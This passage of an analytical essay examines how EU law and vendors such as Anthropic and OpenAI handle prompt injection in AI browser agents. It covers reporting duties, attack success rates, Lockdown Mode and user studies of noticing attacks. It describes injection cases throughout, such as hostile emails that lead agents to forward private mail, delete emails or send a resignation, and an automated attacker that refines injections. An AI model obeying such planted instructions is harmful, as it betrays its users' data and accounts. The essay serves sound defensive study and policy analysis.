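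The programme would be voluntary, however. *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, from the office of Representative Deborah Ross, describes it as a way for AI developers to disclose vulnerabilities in their own models. A developer that ignores a researcher's report could also choose not to enter the flaw in the database.

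## The European duty to report and to tell users

Some vendors in the European Union now have a legal duty to report a flaw once attackers are using it and to tell the users it affects, whereas a FLARE-AI report obliges nobody to act. The duty comes from Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of hardware and software sold in the EU (EUR-Lex, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024).

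Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duty began on 11 September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). Later law does not appear to have changed the duty. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*, a legal summary published after the duty began, gives the same deadlines and duty to inform users as the 2024 text.

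### What a manufacturer has to report

Article 14 applies to manufacturers of "products with digital elements", which are hardware and software products that connect to a device or network, together with any remote processing they need to work. The manufacturer is whoever markets the product under its own name, even if it is free. Medical devices and cars are outside the Act, and open-source software is covered only if someone supplies it commercially. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that the duty extends to products that were already on sale, including those the manufacturer no longer supports.

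Two kinds of event trigger a report. The first is an actively exploited vulnerability, which means there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. Prompt injection fits this definition well, because a model's tendency to follow a stranger's instructions is a susceptibility even if nobody can remove it. A vendor would have trouble using the model's expected behavior as a reason not to report.

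The second trigger is a severe incident. Article 14 defines this broadly enough to include any incident that could harm a product's ability to protect sensitive data. Under that definition, one successful injection against one customer might qualify. Recital 68, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes a narrower category of attacks on the manufacturer's own development or maintenance, such as malicious code slipped into its updates. A successful attack by a criminal would usually count as active exploitation anyway, so the choice between the two readings matters less.

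| Report | Deadline | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | The EU countries where the product is available and, for an incident, whether the manufacturer suspects an unlawful or malicious act |
| Notification | 72 hours after it becomes aware | The general nature of the problem, what the manufacturer has done and what users can do |
| Final report on a vulnerability | 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available | Severity, impact, details of the measure and anything known about the attacker |
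| Final report on an incident | One month after the notification | Severity, impact, likely cause and the measures taken |

Because of the words "or mitigating", a vendor can't put off its final report on a prompt injection vulnerability until it has a complete fix. Removing an assistant's ability to send mail, for example, would start the 14-day period.

The first two deadlines depend on when the manufacturer becomes aware. Under European Commission guidance, that happens when the manufacturer has a reasonable degree of certainty after an initial assessment, according to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report*. The evidence could come from customer complaints, product monitoring or a government agency's warning. But victims of indirect prompt injection often notice nothing, and a manufacturer that keeps few logs may never reach reasonable certainty. The duty is therefore lighter for manufacturers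 that monitor their products badly, at least until the Act's wider security requirements apply.

### Who receives the report

The manufacturer files the report through a website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to one national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), and ENISA normally receives it at the same time. That CSIRT then forwards it to the CSIRTs in the other countries where the product is available.

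A manufacturer reports to the CSIRT in the country where it makes most of its product security decisions. Mondaq's *It’s LIVE* (2026) points out that there is no official list of factors for deciding where that is, and suggests that it will often be an engineering site rather than the head office. A company with no EU establishment reports in the country of its authorised representative or, if it has none, its importer, then its distributor, and finally the country where it has the most users. A small American company that sells an extension directly to users might therefore report in whichever EU country has the most customers.

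The CSIRT may reject a report sent to the wrong country, which leaves little time to correct the mistake before the 24-hour deadline. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) also reports that the first version of the website is only in English and that staff have to type each notification into a form because other software can't connect to the site. Authorities can't fine micro or small enterprises for missing the 24-hour deadline, but they can fine them for missing the later deadlines.

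### The duty to tell users

Article 14(8) separately requires the manufacturer to inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users, and to tell them, where necessary, what they can do to limit the harm. This differs greatly from ordinary coordinated disclosure, in which the public usually hears about a flaw after it is fixed. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the manufacturer can't use the lack of a patch as a reason not to tell users.

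The article sets no deadline in hours for this notice. It implies that the notice must be timely, because if the manufacturer is too slow, the CSIRT may inform users itself when it considers this proportionate and necessary. The article also doesn't specify the form of the notice. For severe incidents, the Act's introduction suggests a website notice, or direct contact where the risk justifies it. A manufacturer's lawyers could accept a notice on a support page even if very few users would see it.

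Affected users are harder to identify for an assistant than for installed software with a faulty version. If the manufacturer can't tell whose assistant read a hostile message, the safe course is to tell all users.

### Three cases

On 27 July 2026 the Commission published 84 pages of guidance on the Act, with 67 examples, use cases and flowcharts, according to Schutzwerk's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026). The guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Formal adoption has to wait until all the translations are ready, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's independent overview, *European Commission guidance on the CRA*.

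Suppose a company sells a browser extension with an assistant that can read and send mail, and attackers are using hostile emails to make the assistant forward private messages. The extension runs on the user's device, so under the guidance it is a product, and the company has to report the attacks. If its staff become reasonably certain of them at 10 am on Monday, the early warning is due by 10 am on Tuesday and the notification by 10 am on Thursday. If the company switches off sending on Friday, it has two weeks from then to file the final report. It also has to tell the affected users.

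It is less clear whether the model behind the extension belongs to the product. Remote processing counts as part of the product if the product needs it for one of its functions and the manufacturer developed the software or was responsible for its development. A model that the company trained itself seems to meet both conditions, but one rented from another developer may fail the second, because the Act leaves out cloud services developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility.

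The extension's maker probably has to report either way. It gave the assistant the power to send mail, and the law firm Lewis Silkin notes that manufacturers must report flaws from third-party components if attackers can exploit them in the finished product. But the model's developer might have no duty under Article 14, and the article doesn't require anyone to warn other companies that build on the same model.

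In the second case, the extension has the same flaw, but only a researcher has demonstrated it, on her own accounts. The company clearly doesn't have to report it, because the definition of active exploitation requires a malicious actor, and recital 68 states that flaws found through good-faith testing should not require a report. The duty to tell users has the same trigger, so the company doesn't have to warn them either. It could know for a year that a single email can empty a customer's mailbox, tell no one, and still comply with Article 14.

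That would change as soon as the company had reliable evidence of an attack, including one that copied the researcher's published work. If she found such evidence first, she could bring the change about sooner by reporting it. Article 15 lets anyone report voluntarily to a CSIRT or ENISA. If an outsider reports active exploitation, the CSIRT must inform the manufacturer without undue delay, and the manufacturer could then hardly claim to be unaware. However, Help Net Security reports that the website will accept voluntary reports only in a later phase.

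In the third case, attackers exploit the same weakness in a chatbot that people can use only through a website. In a passage that Lewis Silkin quotes, the guidance excludes "software that executes remotely and is merely accessed by the user" unless the software supports a product. A chatbot with no app or extension therefore seems to be outside Article 14, even if attackers are stealing its users' conversations. Other EU law may still apply, including the NIS2 directive, which covers cloud services from medium-sized and larger companies.

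Many chatbots also have a phone app that depends on the same servers, which would then probably count as part of the app. If attackers had targeted only website users, a strict reading would still require a report, because the app contains the vulnerability and somebody has exploited it in a real system. A vendor could reply that nobody had attacked the app. The strict reading seems better, since it would be odd to wait until an app user is attacked, but the wording doesn't rule out the vendor's argument.

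Jailbreaks fit the Act poorly on any of these readings. Recital 68 describes active exploitation as a security breach that affects users or other people, and a jailbreak that gets dangerous advice from a chatbot may not breach anyone's security. The jailbreak that led to the US order against Fable 5 would not have qualified as active exploitation even if it had breached security, because Amazon's researchers were not malicious actors.

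### Collecting unpatched flaws in one place

The main objection to such early reports is that they collect descriptions of flaws that attackers can still exploit in one system. Anyone who broke into ENISA's website could learn about weaknesses in many products at once, and a report could also leak from any CSIRT that receives it.

The Act's best defense is that the early reports need little detail. The 24-hour warning can contain almost no technical detail, and the 72-hour notification needs to describe only the general nature of the flaw and the exploit. A full description is due only after a measure to correct or mitigate the flaw is available.

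The Act also limits who sees a report. The CSIRT that first receives it may delay forwarding it for security reasons, for example while a coordinated disclosure is under way. The European Commission adopted more detailed conditions for such delays on 11 December 2025, according to its *Cyber Resilience Act* page. In particularly exceptional cases, such as when wider circulation would create an imminent high risk, ENISA at first receives only general information. If no corrective or mitigating measure exists, the CSIRTs and ENISA must share information on a need-to-know basis.

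This is a reasonable answer for most software. The objection is also weaker than it would be against a duty to report every known flaw, because at least one attacker already knows each flaw covered here. The answer is less reassuring for prompt injection, because even a general description, such as "hostile calendar invitations can make the assistant forward files", may be enough for a skilled attacker, and the full description in the final report may stay useful to attackers after a mitigation.

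Vendors may also worry that a report will help someone sue them. Under the Act, notifying alone doesn't increase the notifier's liability, although the vendor remains liable for any harm the flaw caused.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, also from 2024, defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to: death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

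Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those the Act classes as posing systemic risk, to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Article 73 creates a similar duty for providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, once the rules for those systems apply. These providers must report to national authorities, usually within 15 days. Neither article requires companies to tell affected users.

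Unlike Article 14, these duties don't depend on where the software runs, so they could cover a web-only chatbot. They also don't require a malicious actor, whereas Article 14's trigger for exploited vulnerabilities does. They could cover a jailbreak that contributed to a real attack, but they require serious harm. A leaked mailbox might qualify because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, though it's unclear whether every leak breaches the relevant kind of obligation. A jailbreak that a researcher reports before anyone misuses it would not qualify.

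The AI Act's information duties could matter more to people who build on models. Under Article 53, developers of general-purpose models must give those builders documentation that lets them understand the model's capabilities and limitations. Susceptibility to prompt injection is one such limitation. But Annex XII, which sets the minimum contents, covers items such as the model's input formats, its acceptable uses and the technical means of integrating it. It doesn't require developers to list known attacks or attack success rates. A developer could write that the model "may follow instructions in untrusted content", which wouldn't help a builder compare it with a competitor's model.

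The rules for high-risk systems are more specific. Article 13 requires their instructions to state the expected level of cybersecurity and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. An employer that buys a CV-screening system should therefore learn that hidden text in a CV can change the ranking.

A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements can also satisfy the cybersecurity part of the AI Act, but the two laws' reporting duties remain separate. The March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) left the relationship between the laws to possible later guidance.

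### Which weaknesses would come to light

The next table applies both laws to weaknesses of the kinds already discussed, as if each had arisen with all the duties in force.

| Weakness | Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Injection that criminals use against a mail extension | Report and user notice | Incident report only if serious harm follows and the system or model is covered |
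| EchoLeak, which Microsoft said nobody had exploited | Neither | No incident report |
| Cursor's flaw in opening hostile projects | Neither, without evidence of attacks | No incident report without serious harm |
| A model's general susceptibility to injection | Neither, until attackers exploit it in a product | Perhaps a general statement to builders |
| Jailbreak that produces weapons advice | Probably neither | Incident report only if serious harm follows |

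Most of the flaws researchers have published would therefore fall outside both reporting duties. Whether users are warned between a flaw's discovery and the first attack, when a warning could still protect all of them, depends on the vendor's own policy. The Cyber Resilience Act will improve this somewhat in December 2027, when manufacturers must have a coordinated disclosure policy. That should help with the many AI vendors that lack a public reporting channel, where their products fall under the Act.

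Even when a vendor reports, the public may not see the result. Once a publicly known vulnerability has been fixed or mitigated, ENISA adds it to the European vulnerability database, but only if the manufacturer agrees. ENISA must also write a report on trends every two years, with the first due by September 2028. These reports go to a group of national authorities, but ENISA must include the relevant parts in its wider report on the state of cybersecurity in the EU.

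## What vendors tell the users of browser agents

Anthropic and OpenAI have both warned the public about prompt injection in their browser agents, which read web pages, click and type for a user. The agent reads pages and emails written by strangers while the user is signed in to her mail, her documents or her employer's systems, so a successful injection can reach all those accounts. Public agencies see no complete fix, so the companies have had to tell ordinary people about a weakness that the next update won't remove.

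Anthropic publishes test results, while OpenAI labels risky features and offers a setting that turns many of them off.

### Anthropic's figures for Claude in Chrome

Claude in Chrome, first called Claude for Chrome, is an Anthropic extension that works in the user's browser with her existing logins. Anthropic began piloting it with 1,000 subscribers in August 2025. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* reported that, across 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one attack that worked before the safeguards were added, an email that seemed to come from the user's employer got Claude to delete her emails without asking her.

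The company also tested four browser-specific types of attack, such as malicious form fields that people can't see. The new safeguards cut the success rate of these attacks from 35.7% to 0%.

Willison (2025) called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such a product could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. However, Anthropic ran all these tests in an experimental autonomous mode. In the ordinary mode, Claude asked before high-risk actions such as purchases, so an attentive user had another chance to stop an attack. Anthropic also told the pilot's users to start with trusted sites and to avoid using the extension on financial, legal and medical sites.

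By November 2025 Anthropic had better safeguards and a new test. The test used an automated attacker that tried and combined techniques known to work, with 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic reported that 1.4% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 with the improved safeguards, and added that even a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk".

Anthropic published the newest results in *Claude in Chrome is generally available* in summer 2026. No attack from the original test succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without added safeguards, so Anthropic retired that test. Its replacement uses stronger attacks from professional testers.

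| Published | Attacks | Version tested | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | Pilot | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Summer 2026 | Stronger attacks from professional testers | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7%, with the safeguards of November 2025 |
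| Summer 2026 | The same stronger attacks | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |

With the 2026 safeguards, attacks also failed every time against Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5, but 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. The two main safeguards are detectors, which scan each page or email for likely injections and warn Claude about them, and a classifier, which compares each action Claude is about to take with what the user asked for.

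### How to read an attack success rate

The rates in the table don't form a single trend, as the two results for Opus 4.5 show. With the best safeguards of November 2025, the model failed against 1.4% of attacks in one test and 16.7% in the other. The obvious difference is that the second test used stronger attacks, though Anthropic had also changed the model's settings and its grading method, which may explain some of the gap. Anyone who took 1.4% as a skilled attacker's success rate would have underestimated it by a factor of about twelve.

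The choice of attacks also affects how good a safeguard looks. The pilot's safeguards halved the attack success rate in the August 2025 test. In the November test, the old safeguards reduced the rate for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, only from 13.8% to 10.7%.

Which figure applies also depends on the safeguards in use. Claude in Chrome includes the detectors and the classifier, so the right-hand column applies to its users. For a developer who builds a browser agent on Opus 5 without comparable protection, 3.8% is the better starting point.

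Anthropic's published rates leave out cases where Claude finishes a task without opening the page that contains the attack, so the rate per hostile page on the web is lower than the rate in the table. Anthropic also counts every successful attack equally, whether the attacker empties a mailbox or changes one word in a form. It checked the successful attacks on Fable 5 by hand and says all were in low-severity scenarios.

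These rates are per attempt, and a persistent attacker makes many attempts. If 1% of attempts succeed and the attempts are independent, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. The next table includes this calculation and repeats it for two of Anthropic's published rates. The lowest rate in the table, 0.08%, is the upper limit that Anthropic gives users for Opus 4.8.

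| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2% | 70% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.08% | 0.8% | 8% | 55% |

Real attempts are not independent, though. Suppose that one attack in 100 always works on a certain agent and the other 99 never do, so the success rate is 1%. An attacker who sends each of the 100 attacks once is certain to succeed, but one who picks a single attack at random and sends it 100 times still has only a 1% chance of succeeding.

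The same problem affects estimates of how many people an attack will hurt. Suppose 10,000 users of this agent each encounter one hostile page. On average, 100 of them become victims. But if all the pages contain the same randomly chosen attack, there is a 99% chance of no victims and a 1% chance of 10,000. A vendor that has seen no successful attacks for a year might be well protected, or attackers might not yet have found the attack that works on every user.

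OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker the company built that learns from its failures. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns a full record of how the browser agent would respond. It then revises the injection and tries again, several times, before choosing a final version. OpenAI also trained the attacker with reinforcement learning, so it improved from one attack to the next. In one attack it found, a user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, but a hostile email gets the agent to send the user's resignation to her chief executive instead.

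Unlike OpenAI's attacker, outside attackers can't see the agent's private reasoning, but they can subscribe to the product and practise on their own accounts. Their attacks may get much better over a hundred attempts.

When a new attack works on a current model, Anthropic also adds it to a library used to train later models and safeguards, so an attack that works today may fail next month. An estimate like the 63% is therefore a useful reminder that small rates add up, but the true figure could be much higher or lower.

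A rate of 0% should be read with the same caution. The November 2025 results are based on about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts each. If the 2026 test was of similar size, the true success rate could still be about 0.1%, and that estimate applies only to attacks like the ones tested. The history of Opus 4.5 suggests that the next set of attacks may succeed more often.

### OpenAI's warnings about Atlas

OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in, for macOS in October 2025. At launch, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommended that users run the agent in "logged out mode", where it can't use their credentials, for any task that doesn't need their accounts. He thought logged-in mode was most appropriate for well-defined actions on very trusted sites. Willison worried that OpenAI's talk of several layers of defence would give users a false sense of security, since an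 attacker only has to get through once.

In November, OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) introduced the problem to the general public. A month later, in its post about the automated attacker, OpenAI compared prompt injection to online scams and wrote that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company gave users three pieces of advice:

- Use the logged-out mode where possible, or sign in only to the sites a task needs.
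- Read the agent's requests for confirmation carefully, and check what information it is about to share.
- Give it narrow tasks. A request to review all emails and do whatever is necessary leaves more room for a hostile message to influence the agent.

The post openly states that the risk from this weakness is permanent, but it gives no attack success rate, so readers cannot tell how large that risk is.

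OpenAI has since withdrawn Atlas. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* told users that the browser would stop working on 9 August 2026, and the company's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* later confirmed that it had. According to BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser*, the team found it harder to persuade people to change browsers than to add Atlas's features to the browser they already used, so security doesn't seem to have been the reason for the withdrawal.

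The agent now works in three other places, each with a different level of access. The ChatGPT desktop app has a built-in browser that doesn't share the user's Chrome logins, though she can sign in to sites there. An extension for Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, works in her own Chrome profile, where she may already be signed in to Gmail or Salesforce. The cloud browser runs on a remote computer and can keep working after she leaves the conversation.

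Warnings about these products can go out of date quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* said that the cloud browser worked only on public pages and could not sign in to anything. By August, users could sign in, and the agent stayed signed in for future tasks until the session expired. Someone who had read only the July version might still have believed that the cloud browser couldn't access her accounts.

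### Elevated Risk labels and Lockdown Mode

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced two measures that still apply now that Atlas is no longer available. The "Elevated Risk" label marks features whose risks the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address. Users see the label next to a setting, usually with an explanation or a link to one, but it doesn't disable the feature, so they can decide whether to use it.

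The explanations vary in quality. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* describes two settings with the label. One lets Codex read the user's browser history, though Codex has to ask every time. OpenAI explains that the history can include search terms and internal web addresses, and that a malicious page could make Codex more likely to copy them somewhere the user didn't intend. The other setting lets Codex use any website without asking first. OpenAI explains only that the confirmations will stop, not what might happen as a result.

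OpenAI plans to remove a label once it decides that better safeguards have reduced the risk enough for general use. It doesn't give a threshold, such as an attack success rate, so outsiders can't check whether a removal reflects a real improvement.

Lockdown Mode, by contrast, turns features off. After an injection succeeds, the attacker still has to get data out of the conversation, and Lockdown Mode restricts the connections that could carry it. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists the setting's effects.

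| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only, which may be out of date |
| Agent mode and deep research | Off |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show them in ordinary replies or fetch them from the web |
| File downloads for analysis | Off, but users can still upload files |
| Network access for code written in Canvas (ChatGPT's editing workspace) | Off |
| Connected apps, personal accounts | No live access or changes where these conflict with the protections |
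| Connected apps, managed workspaces | The administrator chooses which apps and actions to allow |
| Memory, sharing of conversations, use of conversations for training | No change |
| Network access in Codex | No change |

At first, only organisations on plans such as ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT for Healthcare could use Lockdown Mode, and their administrators could assign it to staff. In June 2026 OpenAI began extending it to personal and small business accounts. Those users can turn it on in the Security section of Settings and turn it off for a single chat.

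In its February announcement, OpenAI wrote that most users didn't need Lockdown Mode and gave executives at prominent organisations as an example of those who might. The current help page instead describes it as intended for people and organisations that handle sensitive data and want stricter protection, a group that could include almost anyone who connects a mailbox.

Lockdown Mode's restrictions on browsing are the sort of fixed rule that David C recommends, and Willison likes the design for that reason. But the mode protects users of browser agents mainly by disabling the agent. A prompt injection in an uploaded file could still make ChatGPT give a wrong answer, and OpenAI warns that data could also escape through enabled apps or newly discovered techniques.

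The exception for Codex may surprise a user who turns on Lockdown Mode, reasonably assumes that it protects her mailbox, and then asks Codex to work in her Gmail through the Chrome extension. The help page mentions that Codex's network access doesn't change, but doesn't explain what this means for her signed-in accounts. It also doesn't name the built-in browser or the cloud browser, so she has to guess how the limit on live browsing applies to them.

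OpenAI gives administrators more precise advice. It suggests that they avoid letting ChatGPT make changes through an app if an attacker might see the result. For example, posting a comment on a public web page could leak company data as effectively as sending an email. Reading from a trusted app is less risky, though the app may contain data that an attacker wants.

### What each company tells a user

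Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* is the main safety notice for Claude in Chrome. OpenAI spreads its advice across its posts and a help page for each feature.

| | Anthropic, Claude in Chrome | OpenAI, Atlas and its successors |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is an attack to succeed? | "The risk is not zero", and below 0.08% in internal tests of Opus 4.8 | Prompt injection will probably never be fully solved, and some features carry "Elevated Risk" |
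| What could happen? | Data theft, for example bank statements copied into a document | Forwarded tax documents, money sent, files edited or deleted |
| What can the user do? | Stay on trusted sites, use a separate browser profile, approve actions manually, avoid sensitive tasks | Limit logins, check confirmations, give narrow tasks, turn on Lockdown Mode |

Anthropic's answer about likelihood is more informative because it includes a number, but users may misread 0.08% as the chance that a task goes wrong. It is the share of test attacks that succeeded. A user's own risk also depends on how often she meets a hostile page. If she meets one a month, and real attacks succeed no more often than the test ones, her chance of a successful attack within a year is just under 1%. She may reasonably accept that risk, but it should still worry Anthropic, because a million such users would face almost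 10,000 successful attacks a year.

The number is also old. In November 2026 the page still gave the result for Opus 4.8, although Anthropic had published results for newer models on a harder test.

The "Elevated Risk" label has the opposite problem. Users won't mistake it for a precise estimate, but it has only one level, so a user can't tell whether sharing her browser history is more dangerous than letting Codex open any site, or whether either became safer after the last update.

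Both companies explain the consequences of an attack better. Users learn much more from an example such as a forwarded tax document than from the phrase "data exfiltration". OpenAI uses that phrase in its notice about site tools, a newer feature that lets ChatGPT use functions a web page offers. Anthropic also lists signs of an attack on its page, such as Claude opening unexpected websites or asking for sensitive information, and tells users to stop the task and report it. It doesn't suggest checking the sent-mail folder afterwards, which someone who noticed too late would need to do.

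Some of the safety advice conflicts with the reason for having the product. Anthropic recommends Claude in Chrome for internal dashboards and vendor portals that have no other connection to Claude, but on its safety page it strongly advises against using the product for work accounts with sensitive company data, which many internal dashboards contain. OpenAI recommended logged-out browsing for Atlas and now offers a Chrome extension for tasks that need the user's logins. Neither pair of statements is strictly contradictory, since a user could, for example, use Claude only on dashboards that hold nothing sensitive. But users who followed all the safety advice would give up many of the tasks they installed the agent to do.

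Advice to use trusted sites is also weak because a user may rightly trust her mail provider and still receive messages from strangers. Anthropic partly deals with this by warning against sites with content from unknown users, though taken literally that warning would rule out most inboxes.

The advice to use a separate browser profile is better because it protects users even if they don't notice an attack. If the agent's profile has never signed in to a user's bank, an injection can't use that login. OpenAI's built-in browser gives users much the same separation by default, as long as they don't sign in to sensitive accounts there. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* still tells them to treat website content as untrusted and to stop the task if ChatGPT opens the wrong page.

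### Do the notices shift responsibility to users?

A critic could argue that such notices mainly serve to protect the vendor. Anthropic tells users that they "remain responsible for all browser actions" that Claude performs on their behalf, including purchases and messages. OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* states that the standard warranties for its generally available services don't cover labelled features, and that people should turn these features on only if they understand and are comfortable with the risks. Yet the victim of an indirect injection often can't see the hostile text, and knows far less about the model than the company that trained it.

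Vendors first reply that users should be free to choose. OpenAI argues that some people may be comfortable with these risks and should be able to decide whether and how to use the features, particularly with private data. This argument is good when users can understand the choice, such as whether an agent may use their email account, but weaker when the choice depends on how well a classifier works, because users have no way to judge that.

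Vendors can also point to protections that need nothing from the user. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes safeguards against attacks that hide private data in the address of a page the agent opens. Anthropic's detectors and action classifier also run without the user's help. For people who need more protection, ChatGPT has Lockdown Mode, which Stuckey called an excellent tool for those at higher risk but "not meant for everyone". Willison concludes that if some people need Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect anyone against a determined attacker. Stuckey and Willison can both be right, because whether the defaults are good enough for ordinary users depends on how often determined attackers target them.

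The reply about built-in protections is the stronger one, but it makes the responsibility clause harder to defend. In 2025 Claude asked users to confirm high-risk actions, so it made some sense to hold them responsible for what they had approved. The side panel now normally starts in a mode that Anthropic calls "Automatically approve", in which Claude reviews its own actions and blocks those it considers unsafe. Users can switch to approving each action themselves, but by default Anthropic's software now makes most of the decisions, while users are still responsible for the results, according to the page.

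I think it would be fairer to hold the user responsible for what she asked the agent to do, and the vendor for actions that an attacker added and the vendor's safeguards let through. The words "on your behalf" might allow this reading, since a message that Claude sends for an attacker is hardly on the user's behalf. This division would sometimes be hard to apply, because a user who tells an agent to deal with her inbox has authorised many actions. The vendor would also have to share its logs so that the user could show what happened.

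The critic's case is weaker for organisations. In organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, Claude in Chrome is off by default. If an administrator turns it on, it can't open any site until the administrator allows specific sites or changes the default, and the contract that covers patient data still doesn't cover the extension. This leaves responsibility with the hospital, but the hospital knows what the contract excludes and can leave the extension off.

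OpenAI's warranty exclusion creates a different problem because it makes the label a legal term as well as a warning. The label should come off when the feature is safe enough, but it limits what OpenAI promises for as long as it stays on. OpenAI might therefore keep a label longer than the risk justifies, or remove it early to make a feature more attractive, and users couldn't tell which had happened. Publishing the test result behind each removal and setting the warranty terms separately from the label would both help.

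## Whether warnings change what people do

Anthropic and OpenAI both tell users of their browser agents to watch for odd behaviour and to read requests for approval carefully. This advice can only help people who are able to spot a hijacked agent and who still read requests carefully after seeing dozens of them. Researchers tested both abilities in experiments published in 2026, with discouraging results. No experiment on the vendors' notices themselves appears to have been published, so nobody knows whether a safety page, a risk label or an attack success rate changes what users of language models do.

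### Noticing a hijacked agent

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recruited 303 people through a research crowdsourcing site. Most used language models frequently or every day, and 39% worked in IT or other technical jobs. Each person did three tasks with an agent that the researchers had secretly compromised. In one task, hidden text in a CV changed the agent's ranking of job candidates. In another, a hostile email made a mail agent send out private information and delete the evidence. Five of the nine tasks used indirect prompt injection, and the other four tampered with the agent's memory or tools.

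The researchers told participants to concentrate on the tasks and did not mention attacks. Afterwards, they asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. Each participant saw one of three kinds of notice.

| Notice | When people saw it | Attacks noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Static disclaimer | Once, at the start | 8.6% |
| Persistent reminder | Beside every reply | 20.0% |
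| Interactive alert | When a reply was suspicious, with work stopped until they acknowledged it | 25.0% |

Participants missed three out of four attacks even when an alert interrupted them at the right moment. They could explain far fewer attacks than they noticed. With the static disclaimer, they correctly described only 2.7% of the attacks.

The alert helped most when people could easily check the agent's work. It raised the share of attacks people noticed from 9.8% to 50% for a web search, but only from 9.3% to 15% for the mail agent. Li and colleagues suggest that judging whether an email is authentic takes more effort than checking a search result.

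Some warnings also backfired. People who missed the attack often trusted the agent more after seeing reminders or alerts, and one IT professional said the alert had improved their "overall sense of safety". Technical expertise didn't help. With the static disclaimer, IT professionals noticed 6.8% of attacks and everyone else noticed 9.6%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The paper gives two sets of group sizes, 101, 103 and 99 in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another. Only the second set fits the reported overall rate of 14.1%, so the groups with the stronger notices were probably small, and only about 20 people did each task with the alert. The difference between the static disclaimer and the other two notices is large enough to take seriously, but the five-point difference between the reminder and the alert may be due to chance. Every group saw a notice, so the experiment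 can't show whether the static disclaimer was better than no notice. The researchers also knew which replies were hostile, whereas a real product would need a detector, which would sometimes raise false alarms.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. Anthropic attributes such rates largely to habit, and its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" to describe how people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

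A high approval rate alone doesn't show that people approve requests without reading them. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refuses every dangerous request and no others will approve 99.9% of all requests, almost the same as someone who approves everything unread. A high rate could also reflect well-founded trust, for example if the agent is working on a spare copy of a project where any mistake is easy to undo.

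Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they don't approve everything. But a developer may reject a plan because she prefers another approach rather than because she thinks the plan is dangerous.

Separating habit from trust requires measuring how people respond to requests that are dangerous. A research vendor did this for Anthropic with 1,053 paid testers, replacing the text of one approval request in each coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the classifier that Anthropic now uses in place of most approval requests blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests.

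The fall from 17% to 5% is the best evidence of habit, although the testers who get through 50 requests may be the ones who click quickly. The low overall figure is harder to interpret because the testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose. They also faced dangerous commands rather than a prompt injection that they could have traced to its source. Anthropic published the study to justify making the classifier the default, so an independent replication would be valuable.

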